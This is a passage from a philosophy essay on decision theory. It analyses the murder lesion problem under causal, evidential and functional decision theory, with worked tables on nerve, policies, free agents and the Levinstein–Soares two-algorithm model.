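CDT's earlier value of 2 was the average if all 1,000 people fired. Most of the hits in that average came from the 720 people who have good aim but no nerve, and deciding to fire can't make them do it. If Mary had a device that fired the gun when she pressed a button, and pressing it took no nerve, using the device would be worth 2.

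Susan still smokes on this approach. In the population used earlier, a fifth of people smoke. If everyone decides to smoke but only a fifth go through with it, and the lesion affects only which people do, then deciding to smoke is worth 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 more than deciding not to. So Egan gets both of his verdicts from either theory.

A lesion that made people less able to carry out a decision to shoot would have the opposite effect. Suppose that only 10% of people with the lesion, and 80% of people without it, could carry out that decision. Most of those who would miss would then never fire, so deciding to shoot would be worth 0.2 × 0.1 × (−30) + 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.8, nearly three times the value CDT assigns to the act of shooting.

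Mary could also evaluate a general policy, such as shooting any tyrant she gets in her sights. Suppose she has a 10% chance of ever being in that position, and the lesion affects neither this chance nor which policies people adopt. With the original lesion, the three candidates compare as follows:

| What Mary evaluates | Chance of a shot | Credence in the lesion, given this | CDT value | EDT value |
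|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting | 100% | 67% | 2 | −16.7 |
| Deciding to shoot | 24% | 20% | −4 | −4 |
| Adopting the policy | 2.4% | 20% | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The policy looks like a diluted version of the decision, but it can include instructions for what to do with later evidence. If Mary starts to squeeze the trigger and finds it easy, she has learned that she probably has the lesion. A policy of lowering the gun at that point would bring the value back up to 0, provided that she could still stop. (FDT evaluates something else again, the output of the agent's decision procedure.)

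### Cantwell's two descriptions

The philosopher John Cantwell argues that CDT evaluates shooting under one description of Mary's position, while Egan rejects that evaluation on the basis of another description that is inconsistent with the first. Joyce's numbers seem to illustrate Cantwell's point. If Mary's credence that she has the lesion is 0.2, CDT assigns shooting a value of 2. Shooting seems foolish when we picture Mary as someone who is going to shoot, and who should therefore have a credence of 2/3. She can't have both credences at once, and if her credence is 2/3, CDT also recommends not shooting. Cantwell concludes that the case is not a counterexample to CDT.

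Egan can reasonably reply that Mary should be guided by the two-thirds as a *conditional* credence, which she can hold while she is undecided and still has a credence of 0.2 that she has the lesion. Cantwell's argument seems more effective as a warning about intuitions, because a reader who imagines Mary shooting is already using a description of the case that CDT was not given.

Cantwell accepts that the case still reveals a difficulty, because CDT can recommend an act that isn't ratifiable. To decide is to form an intention, and if Mary takes her intention to shoot as evidence of the lesion, she has a reason to abandon it before she acts. He thinks this problem is manageable if decision theory is a theory of rational decision making, not of rational acts. A decision can change what an agent believes independently of the act. Mary could learn something about herself by deciding to shoot,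 even if the gun then jammed.

He also argues that an agent can sometimes bring herself to perform the best act only if she updates her beliefs by *imaging*. Conditioning on Mary shooting discards every possibility in which she doesn't shoot and rescales the rest, which gives the lesion a probability of 2/3. Imaging instead moves the probability of each discarded possibility to the most similar one in which she does shoot. Her brain is the same in both, so the probability of the lesion stays at 0.2. She therefore still values shooting at 2 and keeps her intention to shoot.

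Cantwell treats this as a practical argument for imaging in such cases, but imaging seems to serve Mary badly. It makes sense while she is only supposing that she shoots, but once she has decided to shoot, her decision is a fact she has learned about herself. If the lesion is as common among people who reason this way as among others who shoot, two-thirds of them will stick to their decision by ignoring a good reason to change their minds.

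### Pollock on action omnipotence

John Pollock called the assumption that people can do whatever they choose *action omnipotence*. In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, Pollock (2002) uses a trip to the cinema to show how it goes wrong. He would enjoy a film more than a book at home, but he can only get there by bus, and there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. The possible strike matters to his decision, but the expected value of going to the film averages only over outcomes in which he goes, so it leaves out the risk that he can't.

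The usual remedy is to evaluate *trying* to go. Pollock agrees that this often helps. Someone offers you $10 to wiggle your left index finger in ten minutes, or $100 to wiggle your right one, which may still be paralysed by then. Trying to wiggle the right one is the better choice if it has more than a 10% chance of success. But Pollock points out that people can't always try. If he shows you a wooden block, burns it and asks you to paint it red, nothing you could do would count as trying. You couldn't try even if he had only fooled you into thinking he burned it, because what you can try to do depends on what you believe.

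Since there is always some delay between a decision and the act, Pollock thinks that nobody can be certain of being able to try when the time comes. He therefore multiplies the benefit of trying by the probability of being able to try:

Expected utility of A = P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(do nothing | can try A)]

EV stands for expected value. The subtraction matters because some of what an agent gets doesn't depend on her choice. Suppose you will receive $10 whatever happens. Option A adds $10, but you have only a 50% chance of being able to try it, while option B adds $1 for certain. Discounting the totals by the chance of being able to try each option would give 0.5 × $20 = $10 for A and $11 for B, which wrongly ranks B above A. Discounting only the extra money gives $5 for A and $1 for B.

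Pollock proves that this formula ranks acts in the same order as ordinary expected value ranks the matching conditional policies, such as "try to get to the cinema, if trying is possible". On his account, choosing an act amounts to adopting such a policy.

The formula gives −4 for Mary whether or not people who lose their nerve count as trying to shoot. If they don't count, she has a 24% chance of being able to try. Two-thirds of the people who can try have the lesion, so trying is worth −16.7, and 0.24 × (−16.7) is −4. If they do count, she is certain to be able to try, and trying is worth −4.

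Mary's ability to try to shoot is already settled when she tries, so CDT lets her treat it as evidence about whether she has the lesion, just as she would an urge. The people who can pull the trigger are not a random sample. A follower of CDT could easily overlook this and leave the probability of the lesion at 0.2. She would then value shooting at 2, multiply by 0.24 and get 0.48, which favours shooting.

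### Hedden on options

Pollock considers and rejects the idea that decisions are the things to evaluate. Hedden (2012) defends it in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*. He is interested in what a person ought to do given her own view of the world. In this sense, you ought to give a friend with a headache the pills you reasonably believe are painkillers, even if they are really rat poison.

Hedden's main example is Jane, a hiker who comes to a fast-flowing creek. She can wade across, and of everything she can do, crossing has the highest expected utility. But she seriously doubts that she can do it. The expected utility of *crossing* leaves out the possibility that the current sweeps her away, because in that case she doesn't cross. Hedden thinks it would be bizarre to call her irrational for turning back. He then imagines a twin with the same beliefs and desires who can't cross. If the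 right advice for each woman depended on her actual abilities, neither could work out which advice applied to her.

He concludes that an option must be something the agent can do and believes she can do, and that people with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. He argues that only decisions meet all three conditions. Jane should compare deciding to cross with deciding to turn back, and deciding to cross carries the risk of drowning.

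Hedden presents this as a departure from Richard Jeffrey and David Lewis, who he thinks counted anything an agent is able to do as an option. The blog post *What are our options? (again)* disputes this reading. For Lewis, an agent's options are the most detailed descriptions of her present behaviour that she can make true *at will*, and Jane can't cross a dangerous creek at will. Likewise, if Mary may lack the nerve to fire, shooting isn't an option in Lewis's sense, and calculating its value as though it were an option misapplies his version of CDT.

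Pollock objects to evaluating decisions because they can have consequences of their own. Deciding to run for Congress might make his wife angry, although she would be excited once he was running, and he thinks that her anger at the decision shouldn't count against running. Hedden uses a very similar case to argue for evaluating decisions. Someone would like to stay at home on Sunday, but believes that God punishes people who *decide* to skip church and forgives those who oversleep. If she expects to oversleep anyway, staying at home may have a high expected utility, because she probably wouldn't have decided on it, but that gives her no reason to decide to stay at home.

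Hedden's position seems stronger. A person who is deliberating can perform the act only by deciding to, so she will also face any bad effects of the decision itself. Pollock's formula already includes the harms of trying, such as straining your back on a boulder that won't move, and it is hard to see why the harms of deciding should be treated differently.

The account implies that the −4 is the relevant value for Mary. It may even imply that deciding to shoot isn't one of her options. Hedden discusses Michael Bratman's view that a person can't decide to do something if she believes the decision would be ineffective. Mary thinks she would freeze three times out of four. If that amounts to believing that she would freeze, then on Bratman's view she can't decide to shoot, though she could presumably still decide to try.

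### Planning around one's own failures

Should a person take her own likely failures into account, or should she aim for the best thing she could do? In the standard example, an editor invites Professor Procrastinate to write something. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes it, and the worst is that he accepts and never writes it. He could write it, but he wouldn't if he accepted.

In *Oughts, options, and actualism*, Jackson and Pargetter (1986) defend *actualism*, the view that whether he ought to accept depends on what he would actually do afterwards. He wouldn't write if he accepted, so he ought to decline. *Possibilists* hold that he ought to accept, because he could accept and write. The actualist answer is awkward because Jackson and Pargetter also hold that he ought to accept and write, and he can't do that and decline.

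They reply in a passage quoted in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009). Procrastinate ought to decline only because he wouldn't write if he accepted. If he did accept and write, that reason wouldn't hold, and he would have no obligation to decline. So he can do everything he ought to do, although he won't.

Hedden points out that this works for an "ought" that depends on the facts but not for one that depends on the agent's beliefs, because writing the article next month can't change what Procrastinate believes now. On Hedden's account there is no conflict to explain, because accepting and writing was never one of Procrastinate's options. He should decide to decline. He may still deserve criticism for being weak-willed, but not for this decision.

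Some philosophers worry that such advice excuses people too easily. Portmore argues in *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control* that when we work out what someone ought to do, we should not hold fixed the beliefs, desires and intentions she will form in response to reasons, because she has as much control over those as over her acts. If Procrastinate will put off writing because he will prefer to watch television, he can't treat that preference as a fact outside his control.

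Mary has a better excuse, because a failure of nerve that depends on the state of her brain is not a response to reasons. Portmore's argument therefore doesn't stop her from planning around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes the debate between actualists and possibilists as being about how a person would *freely* act. Whether someone freezes because she lacks a lesion is hardly a fact about how she would freely act, so a possibilist could agree that Mary should take it as given.

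Mary's risk also differs from Procrastinate's. He should decline because he probably won't follow through, but if Mary doesn't follow through, nothing happens. She should worry about succeeding in pulling the trigger, because most people who manage to pull it miss.

### If the lesion causes the decision

An obvious objection is that all this only moves the problem back a step. A lesion that can give people nerve could just as well make them decide to shoot. The three stories below all produce Joyce's frequencies, with 160 misses and 80 hits for every 1,000 people:

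| | Lesion affects nerve only | Lesion affects both | Lesion affects decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide to shoot, with and without the lesion | 100%, 100% | 100%, 20% | 80%, 10% |
| Carry out that decision, with and without the lesion | 80%, 10% | 80%, 50% | 100%, 100% |
| Chance that the decision leads to a shot | 24% | 67% | 100% |
| Credence in the lesion, given the decision | 20% | 56% | 67% |
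| CDT value of deciding to shoot | −4 | −0.8 | 2 |
| EDT value of deciding to shoot | −4 | −11.1 | −16.7 |

The objection succeeds completely in the right-hand column. Everyone there carries out her decision, so the decision is as strong evidence of the lesion as the shot was, and CDT and EDT disagree as they did at the start. Evaluating policies wouldn't help if the lesion also influenced which policies people adopt.

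The middle column is more encouraging for CDT. The lesion does influence decisions there, and although the theories differ on how bad it would be to decide to shoot, they all imply that Mary shouldn't. With Joyce's payoffs and a credence of 0.2 in the lesion, CDT favours deciding to shoot only if people without the lesion carry out the decision more than three-quarters as often as people with it. We can't tell whether they do from the frequencies of shooting, because these are the same in every column. An objection to CDT that relies on these frequencies also has to assume that people who decide to shoot nearly always shoot, or at least that the lesion makes little difference to whether they do.

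Hedden discusses a related worry about outside interference, in which a demon watches a person's brain and strikes her down if she is about to make a certain decision. He replies that the demands of rationality don't apply to her, because she has lost the capacity to exercise her reason. This reply might cover a lesion that made some decisions impossible, but not one that only makes a decision more likely, since Mary would still be weighing reasons, making up her mind and wanting to know what to do.

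The tickle defence may help where Hedden's reply doesn't. A lesion that changes what the agent wants or believes leaves traces that she may be able to notice before she decides. The tickle defence had most trouble with lesions that take effect after deliberation, but Hedden's reply, which evaluates decisions, deals with those that only determine whether she can carry out her decision. Neither method helps with a lesion that changes how she gets from her reasons to a decision and leaves no trace she can detect.

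## Model an agent who only partly follows her decision theory

FDT evaluates the output of Mary's decision procedure, which is different from both the shot and her decision to shoot. This makes the murder lesion harder to describe, because FDT treats the procedure as a mathematical function, and brain damage can't change what a function outputs. A follower of FDT therefore has to know how the lesion and Mary's reasoning together produce the shot, which Egan and Joyce leave out.

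### The FDT formula

A function takes inputs and returns an output. The function in FDT takes an agent's credences (P), her graph of what depends on what (G), her utilities and her observations, and it returns an act. The formula resembles the one for CDT, except that the agent supposes a change in the function's output instead of a change in her act:

FDT value of a = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) × u(a, s)

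The two formulas can give different results when something besides the act depends on the function. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this kind of dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both are working properly, both display 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, although neither influences the other. Imagining that the sum itself is different requires imagining that both displays change. But if both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and imagining one green gives no reason to imagine the other green.

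In Newcomb's problem, the predictor works out what the agent's decision function will output, so arrows run from that function to both the act and the prediction. FDT therefore assigns the options the same values as EDT, 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both, and recommends taking one.

In the smoking lesion problem, an arrow runs from the decision function to smoking, but not to the lesion or to cancer. The lesion is equally likely under either output, so smoking comes out 1,000 ahead, as it does under CDT. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) states the general rule that FDT agrees with CDT whenever the agent's act is the only thing that depends on her decision function.

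The formula has the agent compare two outputs of a function that has only one output for any given inputs, so she has to suppose something mathematically impossible about at least one of them. *New paper*, a post in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the theory, compares this to asking how the world would look if a different number were the largest in the set {1, 2, 3}. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible. They accept that nobody yet has a general method for working out what depends on a function's output. In the problems discussed here, the graph supplies that information.

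### Predictors, lesions and cases in between

FDT needs to distinguish things that depend on the agent's reasoning from things that are merely correlated with it. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects that this distinction is not sharp. It describes a physical condition that inclines people to take one box and also causes money to be in that box. Under FDT this is a mere correlation, so an agent should take both boxes. But suppose the money is in the box because someone checks people for the condition and puts it there for those who have it. The critique assumes that followers of FDT would now take one box, and criticizes this change as arbitrary.

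An example in *Cheating Death in Damascus* suggests that followers of FDT would still take both boxes. In the example, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor uses only eye colour. A blue-eyed follower of FDT who knows this takes both boxes too, because the prediction doesn't depend on how she reasons. It makes no difference that a person made the prediction.

The same distinction applies to Mary if her aim is steady but one of Alfred's guards may have bent the sights of her gun. Suppose the guard scanned everyone's brain and bent the gun sights of the 20% who have a harmless abnormality. The probability of a miss is then 0.2 whatever Mary's function outputs, so shooting has an FDT value of 2. Now suppose the guard instead worked through Mary's reasoning, with 99% accuracy, and bent the sights if he concluded that she would shoot. Shooting is then worth 0.99 × (−30) + 0.01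 × 10 = −29.6, and FDT recommends not shooting.

It seems reasonable to treat these two guards differently, since only the second responds to Mary's conclusion. A guard who knows only that she has studied a lot of decision theory is a harder case. Levinstein and Soares accept that FDT needs an account of when two procedures are similar enough to vary together, and that none exists.

The critique also doubts that there is any fact about which function a physical object computes. Its example is a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The calculator may be computing a different function, or it may be computing the same one in a country where a minus sign marks positive numbers. This worry is most serious for predictors, because applying FDT requires deciding whether they compute the agent's function. It is less serious for a lesion that makes someone's hands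 shake, which isn't plausibly computing that function.

### A lesion that changes the agent's tastes

A lesion can influence people who all follow FDT if it changes the inputs to the function. Yudkowsky and Soares use this idea to make the smoking lesion problem precise. In their model, Susan values smoking at 1,000 if she has the lesion and at −1 if she doesn't. Her utilities are among the inputs, so the function can give different outputs with and without the lesion. She can't tell by introspection which calculation she is performing.

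The calculation she performs if she has the lesion affects what she does only if she has it, because otherwise the other calculation controls her act. If the probability of the lesion is *p*, an output of "smoke" is therefore better than "refrain" by *p* × 1,000. At the earlier probability of 0.1, the expected value is 892,100 for "smoke" and 892,000 for "refrain", so the output is "smoke". In the other calculation, smoking is slightly unpleasant, so the output is "refrain".

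Everyone with the lesion then smokes and nobody else does, even though the whole population follows FDT. But the model requires Susan to calculate with a utility of 1,000 for smoking without knowing whether she likes smoking. Eells complained that such uncertainty about one's own desires is contrived, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree.

The murder lesion, as Joyce describes it, cannot work through Mary's tastes. She cares only about whether shooting will leave her fellow citizens better off, and she knows that this is all she cares about, so the lesion must affect her act in some other way. If it did work through tastes, FDT would recommend holding fire. Suppose the lesion made people want Alfred dead, and only those people performed the calculation that might output "shoot". All of them would miss, so at Joyce's payoffs that output would be worth 0.2 × (−30) = −6.

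### Why the lesion can't change the output

An obvious way to apply FDT to Mary is to take CDT's causal graph and replace the act with the function, so that an arrow runs from the lesion to the function's output. Levinstein and Soares point out that FDT would then give the same answer as CDT. That would be embarrassing for them, because they think CDT goes wrong by ignoring the dependence that FDT adds.

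However, they have an independent reason to reject the graph. No arrow can run from the lesion to the function's output, because once the inputs are fixed, the output is the same whether or not the person computing it has a lesion. Similarly, a damaged calculator can display 7337 for 6288 + 1048, but the sum is still 7336.

Joyce's story nevertheless implies that people with the lesion shoot eight times as often as people without it. If all these people had Mary's beliefs and desires and followed FDT completely, either all of them would shoot or none would. Something other than FDT must therefore affect what at least some of them do. Levinstein and Soares conclude that Joyce's description is incomplete for FDT, because it doesn't specify how the lesion and FDT jointly produce the act. A causal decision theorist may not notice the gap, because she imagines intervening on the act itself, after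 the lesion has had whatever influence it has.

The argument applies to CDT too, because the CDT formula gives a single answer for given credences and utilities unless there is a tie. So people who all followed CDT from the same starting point could not shoot at rates of 80% and 10%, except perhaps at Joyce's equilibrium, where the lesion could influence how they broke the tie.

### Two built-in algorithms

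Levinstein and Soares complete the story with a simple model, which they present as one of many possibilities. Everyone is born with one of two algorithms:

- The shooting algorithm makes a person shoot automatically with probability *y*. Otherwise she does whatever FDT recommends.
- The abstaining algorithm makes a person abstain automatically with probability *y*. Otherwise she does whatever FDT recommends.

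The lesion ruins a person's aim and affects which algorithm she has. With the lesion, she has the shooting algorithm with probability *x* and the abstaining algorithm with probability 1 − *x*. Without it, the probabilities are swapped.

A person has a hardwired disposition if she shoots or abstains automatically, whatever her decision theory recommends, and is a free agent if her decision theory determines what she does. So *y* is the share of the population with hardwired dispositions, and *x* measures how strongly the lesion correlates with the shooting algorithm.

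Levinstein and Soares leave *x* and *y* open. If *x* is 0.9 and *y* is 0.5, a population of 1,000 divides up as follows:

| | Lesion | No lesion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot automatically | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Abstain automatically | 10 | 360 | 370 |
| Free agents | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

FDT's output changes only what the 500 free agents do. If the output is "abstain", they get 0. If it is "shoot", 100 of them miss and 400 hit, for a total of 100 × (−30) + 400 × 10 = 1,000. Averaged over the whole population, "shoot" is better by 1.

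The general result takes a few more steps. Among people with the lesion, free agents can have either algorithm, so their share of the population is

0.2 × x × (1 − y) + 0.2 × (1 − x) × (1 − y) = 0.2 × (1 − y)

The *x* cancels out. It cancels in the same way for people without the lesion, and their free agents make up 0.8 × (1 − *y*) of the population. If FDT's output is "shoot" instead of "abstain", the gain is

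(1 − y) × (0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10) = 2 − 2y

The automatic shooters also affect the average, but by the same amount whatever FDT recommends. In the example they lower it by 2.3, so the whole population averages −2.3 if FDT recommends abstaining and −1.3 if it recommends shooting.

The gain is 2 when everyone is free, the same value CDT gave to shooting at the start. It falls as hardwired dispositions become more common and reaches 0 when nobody is free. It is never negative, so Levinstein and Soares conclude that FDT should recommend shooting. When Mary's disposition determines what she does, the recommendation makes no difference, and when FDT determines it, shooting is worth 2 on average.

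This assumes that people with and without the lesion are equally likely to be free. The lesion influences which hardwired disposition a person has, but not whether she acts on it. So a fifth of the free agents have the lesion, the same proportion as in the whole population. In the earlier example about nerve, deciding to shoot was worth −4 because the lesion made people more likely to carry out that decision.

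### Why people who shoot still do badly

If FDT recommends shooting, the 500 free agents in the example join the 130 people who shoot automatically:

| | People | Share with the lesion | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic shooters | 130 | 69% | −17.7 |
| Free agents who shoot | 500 | 20% | 2 |
| Everyone who shoots | 630 | 30% | −2.1 |

People who abstain get 0, so they do better on average than people who shoot. Levinstein and Soares reply that the difference comes from factors FDT can't affect. The automatic shooters would shoot, and mostly miss, whatever FDT recommended. If the free agents abstained because of those losses, they would give up an average gain of 2 each and prevent none of the misses.

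Mary may not know whether she is free. Suppose she finds herself about to shoot. She should then put the probability that she has the lesion at 30%, the figure for everyone who shoots, and shooting looks like a mistake because 30% is above the threshold of 25%. But she can change her mind only if she is free, and only 20% of free agents have the lesion. So in the cases where she could change her mind, she would do better on average to shoot. I think this is the best argument for Levinstein and Soares's verdict, provided their model is right about who is free.

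The reply also clarifies how followers of FDT judge success. Levinstein and Soares compare the results of two possible outputs, and the people who shoot automatically are the same in both. This differs from telling Mary to do whatever the more successful people do, which is how someone might understand the intuition driving FDT. *On Functional Decision Theory*, which is critical of the theory, describes that intuition as the idea that the rational pattern of behaviour is the one that is good for the agent.

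A defender of CDT can say the same thing, so the two-algorithm model gives no reason to prefer FDT to CDT. If we replace FDT with CDT in the model, the free agents who shoot still get 2 on average. CDT's recommendation is also stable. The lesion doesn't affect the calculation, so Mary can work out that CDT favours shooting without learning anything about her brain, and her credence in the lesion stays at 0.2. Levinstein and Soares object that followers of CDT lose on average, but they rely on a different story, in which a follower's shot remains strong evidence that she has the lesion.

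### Modelling Paul's button

FDT can give a different verdict on the Psychopath Button, depending on what it means to be a psychopath. Levinstein and Soares prefer to define psychopathy by what a person would do in various circumstances. Paul's function determines what he would do, so arrows run from it both to pressing the button and to being a psychopath. If the function outputs "press", Paul is a psychopath and the button kills him. FDT therefore recommends not pressing the button.

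In a footnote they mention that one could instead model psychopathy the way they model the lesion, as something that bypasses Paul's reasoning and partly controls his act directly. FDT would then hold fixed the initial probability that he is a psychopath, and would recommend pressing if that probability was low enough.

Probably not everyone who shares Egan's verdict on Paul first decides whether psychopathy is a set of dispositions or a condition that bypasses reasoning. FDT reliably agrees with them only if it is a set of dispositions. Mary's lesion can't be read that way, because a lesion that makes her hands shake is a physical condition and doesn't consist in what she would decide to do. So FDT recommends the shot that Egan considers irrational.

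### Do Joyce's frequencies fit the model?

Levinstein and Soares don't check whether their model can produce the frequencies in Joyce's story, but the arithmetic is short. Suppose that the frequencies describe a population of the kind in the model, and that FDT recommends shooting. Every free agent then shoots, so anyone who abstains must do so automatically. In Joyce's story, 20% of people with the lesion and 90% of people without it abstain. This requires

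(1 − x) × y = 0.2

x × y = 0.9

Adding the two equations gives *y* = 1.1. But *y* is a probability and can't be more than 1, so no values of *x* and *y* work.

Now suppose that FDT recommends abstaining. Anyone who shoots must then do so automatically, which requires

x × y = 0.8

(1 − x) × y = 0.1

Solving these equations gives *y* = 0.9 and *x* = 8/9, so a tenth of the population is free. But with *y* at 0.9, the gain from recommending shooting is 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, so FDT would recommend shooting after all. Once the free agents followed that advice, the rates of shooting would rise from 80% and 10% to 90% and 20%.

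So the model has no consistent solution if Joyce's frequencies describe people who follow FDT when they are free. Part of the trouble is that Levinstein and Soares use *x* twice, making the shooting algorithm exactly as common among people with the lesion as the abstaining algorithm is among people without it. Nothing in the story requires this. Suppose instead that 7/9 of people with the lesion have the shooting algorithm, that nobody else has it, and that *y* is 0.9 for everyone:

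| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot automatically | 140 | 0 |
| Abstain automatically | 40 | 720 |
| Free agents, who shoot | 20 | 80 |

There are now 160 misses and 80 hits, as in Joyce's story, and FDT consistently recommends shooting. People who shoot average −16.7, but the free agents among them average 2 and make every hit. This version of the model illustrates Levinstein and Soares's conclusion better than their own.

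The drawback of this repair is that at least 90% of the population has to be hardwired, since 90% of people without the lesion abstain and all of them must be abstaining automatically. FDT then has very little influence on who shoots, and recommending shooting adds at most 0.2 to the average payoff.

### Frequencies that depend on the agent's theory

In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), Soares argues that whether a problem is consistent can depend on how the agent in it decides, and he doesn't regard this kind of inconsistency as a defect in FDT. He says the murder lesion problem has natural readings on which CDT accepts the problem and FDT forces a contradiction, but he doesn't spell them out.

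His example of a contradiction involves an agent who can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If that happens, she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. She is told that she takes the $100 if and only if a cosmic ray hits her. A follower of EDT reasons that taking the $100 would mean a net loss of $900, so she takes the $1. As long as she does this, the statement is true. A follower of CDT or FDT takes the $100 anyway, which shows that the statement was false.

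The murder lesion has the same structure when *y* is 0.9 and *x* is 8/9. Suppose that everyone in the population follows EDT when free, and that people can't tell whether they are free. If the free agents abstain, only automatic shooters shoot, and two-thirds of those have the lesion. Shooting therefore has an EDT value of −16.7, so the free agents do abstain, and the population matches Joyce's frequencies exactly. Free agents who follow FDT would shoot, which would make the frequencies false and gain each of them 2 on average.

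Followers of EDT would also shoot if they knew they were free. They would then put the probability of the lesion at 0.2 given either act, as the tickle defence would suggest. Their reason for abstaining depends on being unable to tell their own reasoning from a hardwired disposition.

With fewer hardwired people, EDT can support either answer. Suppose *y* is only 0.2 and *x* is 0.9. In a population of 1,000, there are 52 automatic shooters, 36 of whom have the lesion. If free agents abstain, people who shoot average −17.7, so EDT favours abstaining. If free agents shoot, 196 shooters miss and 656 hit, for an average of 0.8, so EDT favours shooting. So EDT's advice to an agent depends on what she already expects people like her to do. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint about EDT in Newcomb's problem, where an agent who starts out certain that she will take both boxes takes both.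 FDT avoids this because recommending shooting is worth 2 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.6 more than recommending abstaining, whatever Mary expects.

Joyce's frequencies may describe people who don't follow FDT, with Mary as an exception. If so, the story is consistent, and neither the 80% nor the 10% affects the FDT value of shooting. That value depends on the payoffs, how common the lesion is, and the assumption that Mary is as likely to be free with the lesion as without it.

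## Test whether the lesion changes who can follow the theory

Levinstein and Soares's argument for shooting assumes that people with the lesion are free agents as often as everyone else, but Joyce's story doesn't guarantee this. If the lesion affects how often people can follow their decision theory, FDT may recommend that Mary not shoot.

### Why hardwired people drop out

*Cheating Death in Damascus* says that the hardwired cases "do not factor into" FDT's deliberations. This is arithmetically correct, since those cases affect the average by the same amount whatever FDT recommends.

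The idea is older than FDT. Neal reports that the philosopher J. L. Mackie thought it "idle" to ask what to do in Newcomb's problem if a person's earlier character has already determined her choice. Mackie was less firm about cases in which her character only inclines her one way. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, makes a similar point about an agent who has bound herself in advance to take one box. When the time comes, she is just carrying out her plan and decides nothing. An automatic shooter also decides nothing, although she never made a plan.

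But Levinstein and Soares go further and say that, insofar as FDT controls what Mary does, it should take into account only "the initial probability that you have the lesion", along with the payoffs and the graph. This doesn't follow. If FDT determines Mary's act, the act gives her no *further* evidence about the lesion, but the fact that she is free may already be evidence about it. Her freedom isn't evidence about the lesion in their model, but it could be in others.

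### Two models with the same frequencies

Two models, neither from the literature, show how much this matters. Both use Joyce's payoffs, and in both, 80% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it shoot if the free agents shoot.

- **Model A.** The lesion often takes over a person's trigger finger. Of the people with the lesion, 70% shoot automatically, 20% abstain automatically and 10% are free. Of the people without it, 90% abstain automatically and 10% are free. (This is the repaired version of Levinstein and Soares's two-algorithm model.)
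- **Model B.** Most people have an inhibition that stops them from firing at a human being, and the lesion usually removes it. Of the people with the lesion, 80% are free, compared with 10% of the people without it. All the others abstain automatically.

In a population of 1,000, the numbers are:

| | A: lesion | A: no lesion | B: lesion | B: no lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot automatically | 140 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
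| Abstain automatically | 40 | 720 | 40 | 720 |
| Free agents | 20 | 80 | 160 | 80 |

If the free agents shoot, both models produce 160 misses and 80 hits, for a total of 160 × (−30) + 80 × 10 = −4,000. If the free agents abstain, the 140 automatic shooters in Model A still miss, for a total of −4,200. In Model B, nobody fires.

| Recommendation | Average in Model A | Average in Model B |
|---|---|---|
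| Shoot | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Abstain | −4.2 | 0 |

FDT therefore recommends shooting in Model A and abstaining in Model B. Someone who recorded only who fired, who hit and who had the lesion could not tell the two populations apart. They differ in how many misses a recommendation could prevent. It could prevent all 160 in Model B but only 20 in Model A, where preventing them would avoid losses totaling 600 but give up hits worth 800.

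Joyce's emphasis on nerve fits Model B better, and he doesn't mention anyone who fires against her own judgement. Model B is close to the earlier example about nerve, where a decision to shoot was also worth −4. Model B is a counterexample to Levinstein and Soares's remark about the initial probability, but it is not a counterexample to FDT, because they accept that other ways of filling in the details can have different correct answers.

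One objection to Model B is that if its free agents followed FDT, nobody would shoot, so there would be no shooting rates of 80% and 10%. Those rates would have to come from people who reason differently, such as followers of CDT who calculate once from a credence of 0.2 and then shoot.

With a small change to the population, the free agents can follow FDT. Suppose that 80% of people with the lesion shoot automatically and 20% are free. Of the people without it, 10% shoot automatically, 80% abstain automatically and 10% are free. If the free agents abstain, the shooting rates are 80% and 10%. Recommending shooting instead would add 40 misses and 80 hits, lowering the average from −4.0 to −4.4. FDT therefore recommends abstaining, and when the free agents follow it, the frequencies remain the ones Joyce gives.

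### The four-thirds rule

The general rule takes one line of algebra. Let *f* be the share of people with the lesion who are free, and *g* the share of people without it who are free. If FDT recommends shooting instead of abstaining, the average changes by

0.2 × f × (−30) + 0.8 × g × 10 = 8g − 6f

This is positive only if *f* is less than 4/3 of *g*. In Levinstein and Soares's model, a share *y* of each group is hardwired, so *f* and *g* are both 1 − *y* and the formula gives their result of 2 − 2*y*.

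| Free, with the lesion | Free, without it | Share of free agents with the lesion | Gain from recommending shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Model A) | 10% | 20% | 0.2 |
| 13.3% | 10% | 25% | 0 |
| 20% | 10% | 33% | −0.4 |
| 80% (Model B) | 10% | 67% | −4 |

The third column shows that this is the familiar threshold of 1/4, applied to the free agents instead of the whole population. People with the lesion are 20% of the population, so they don't have to be much more likely than others to be free before they make up a quarter of the free agents.

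Anyone who accepts Joyce's frequencies and thinks that FDT recommends shooting must, by the rule, meet a demanding condition, which is that more than five in six of the misses come from people who could not have held their fire. If the free agents shoot, *g* can't be more than 10%, because the other 90% of people without the lesion abstain. By the rule, *f* must then be below 13.3%, which is at most 26 of the 200 people with the lesion. But 160 of those 200 people shoot and miss, so free agents can account for at most 26 of the 160 misses.

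The figure of 4/3 depends on the payoffs and on how common the lesion is. In general, *f* ÷ *g* has to be less than

(chance of no lesion × gain from a hit) ÷ (chance of the lesion × loss from a miss)

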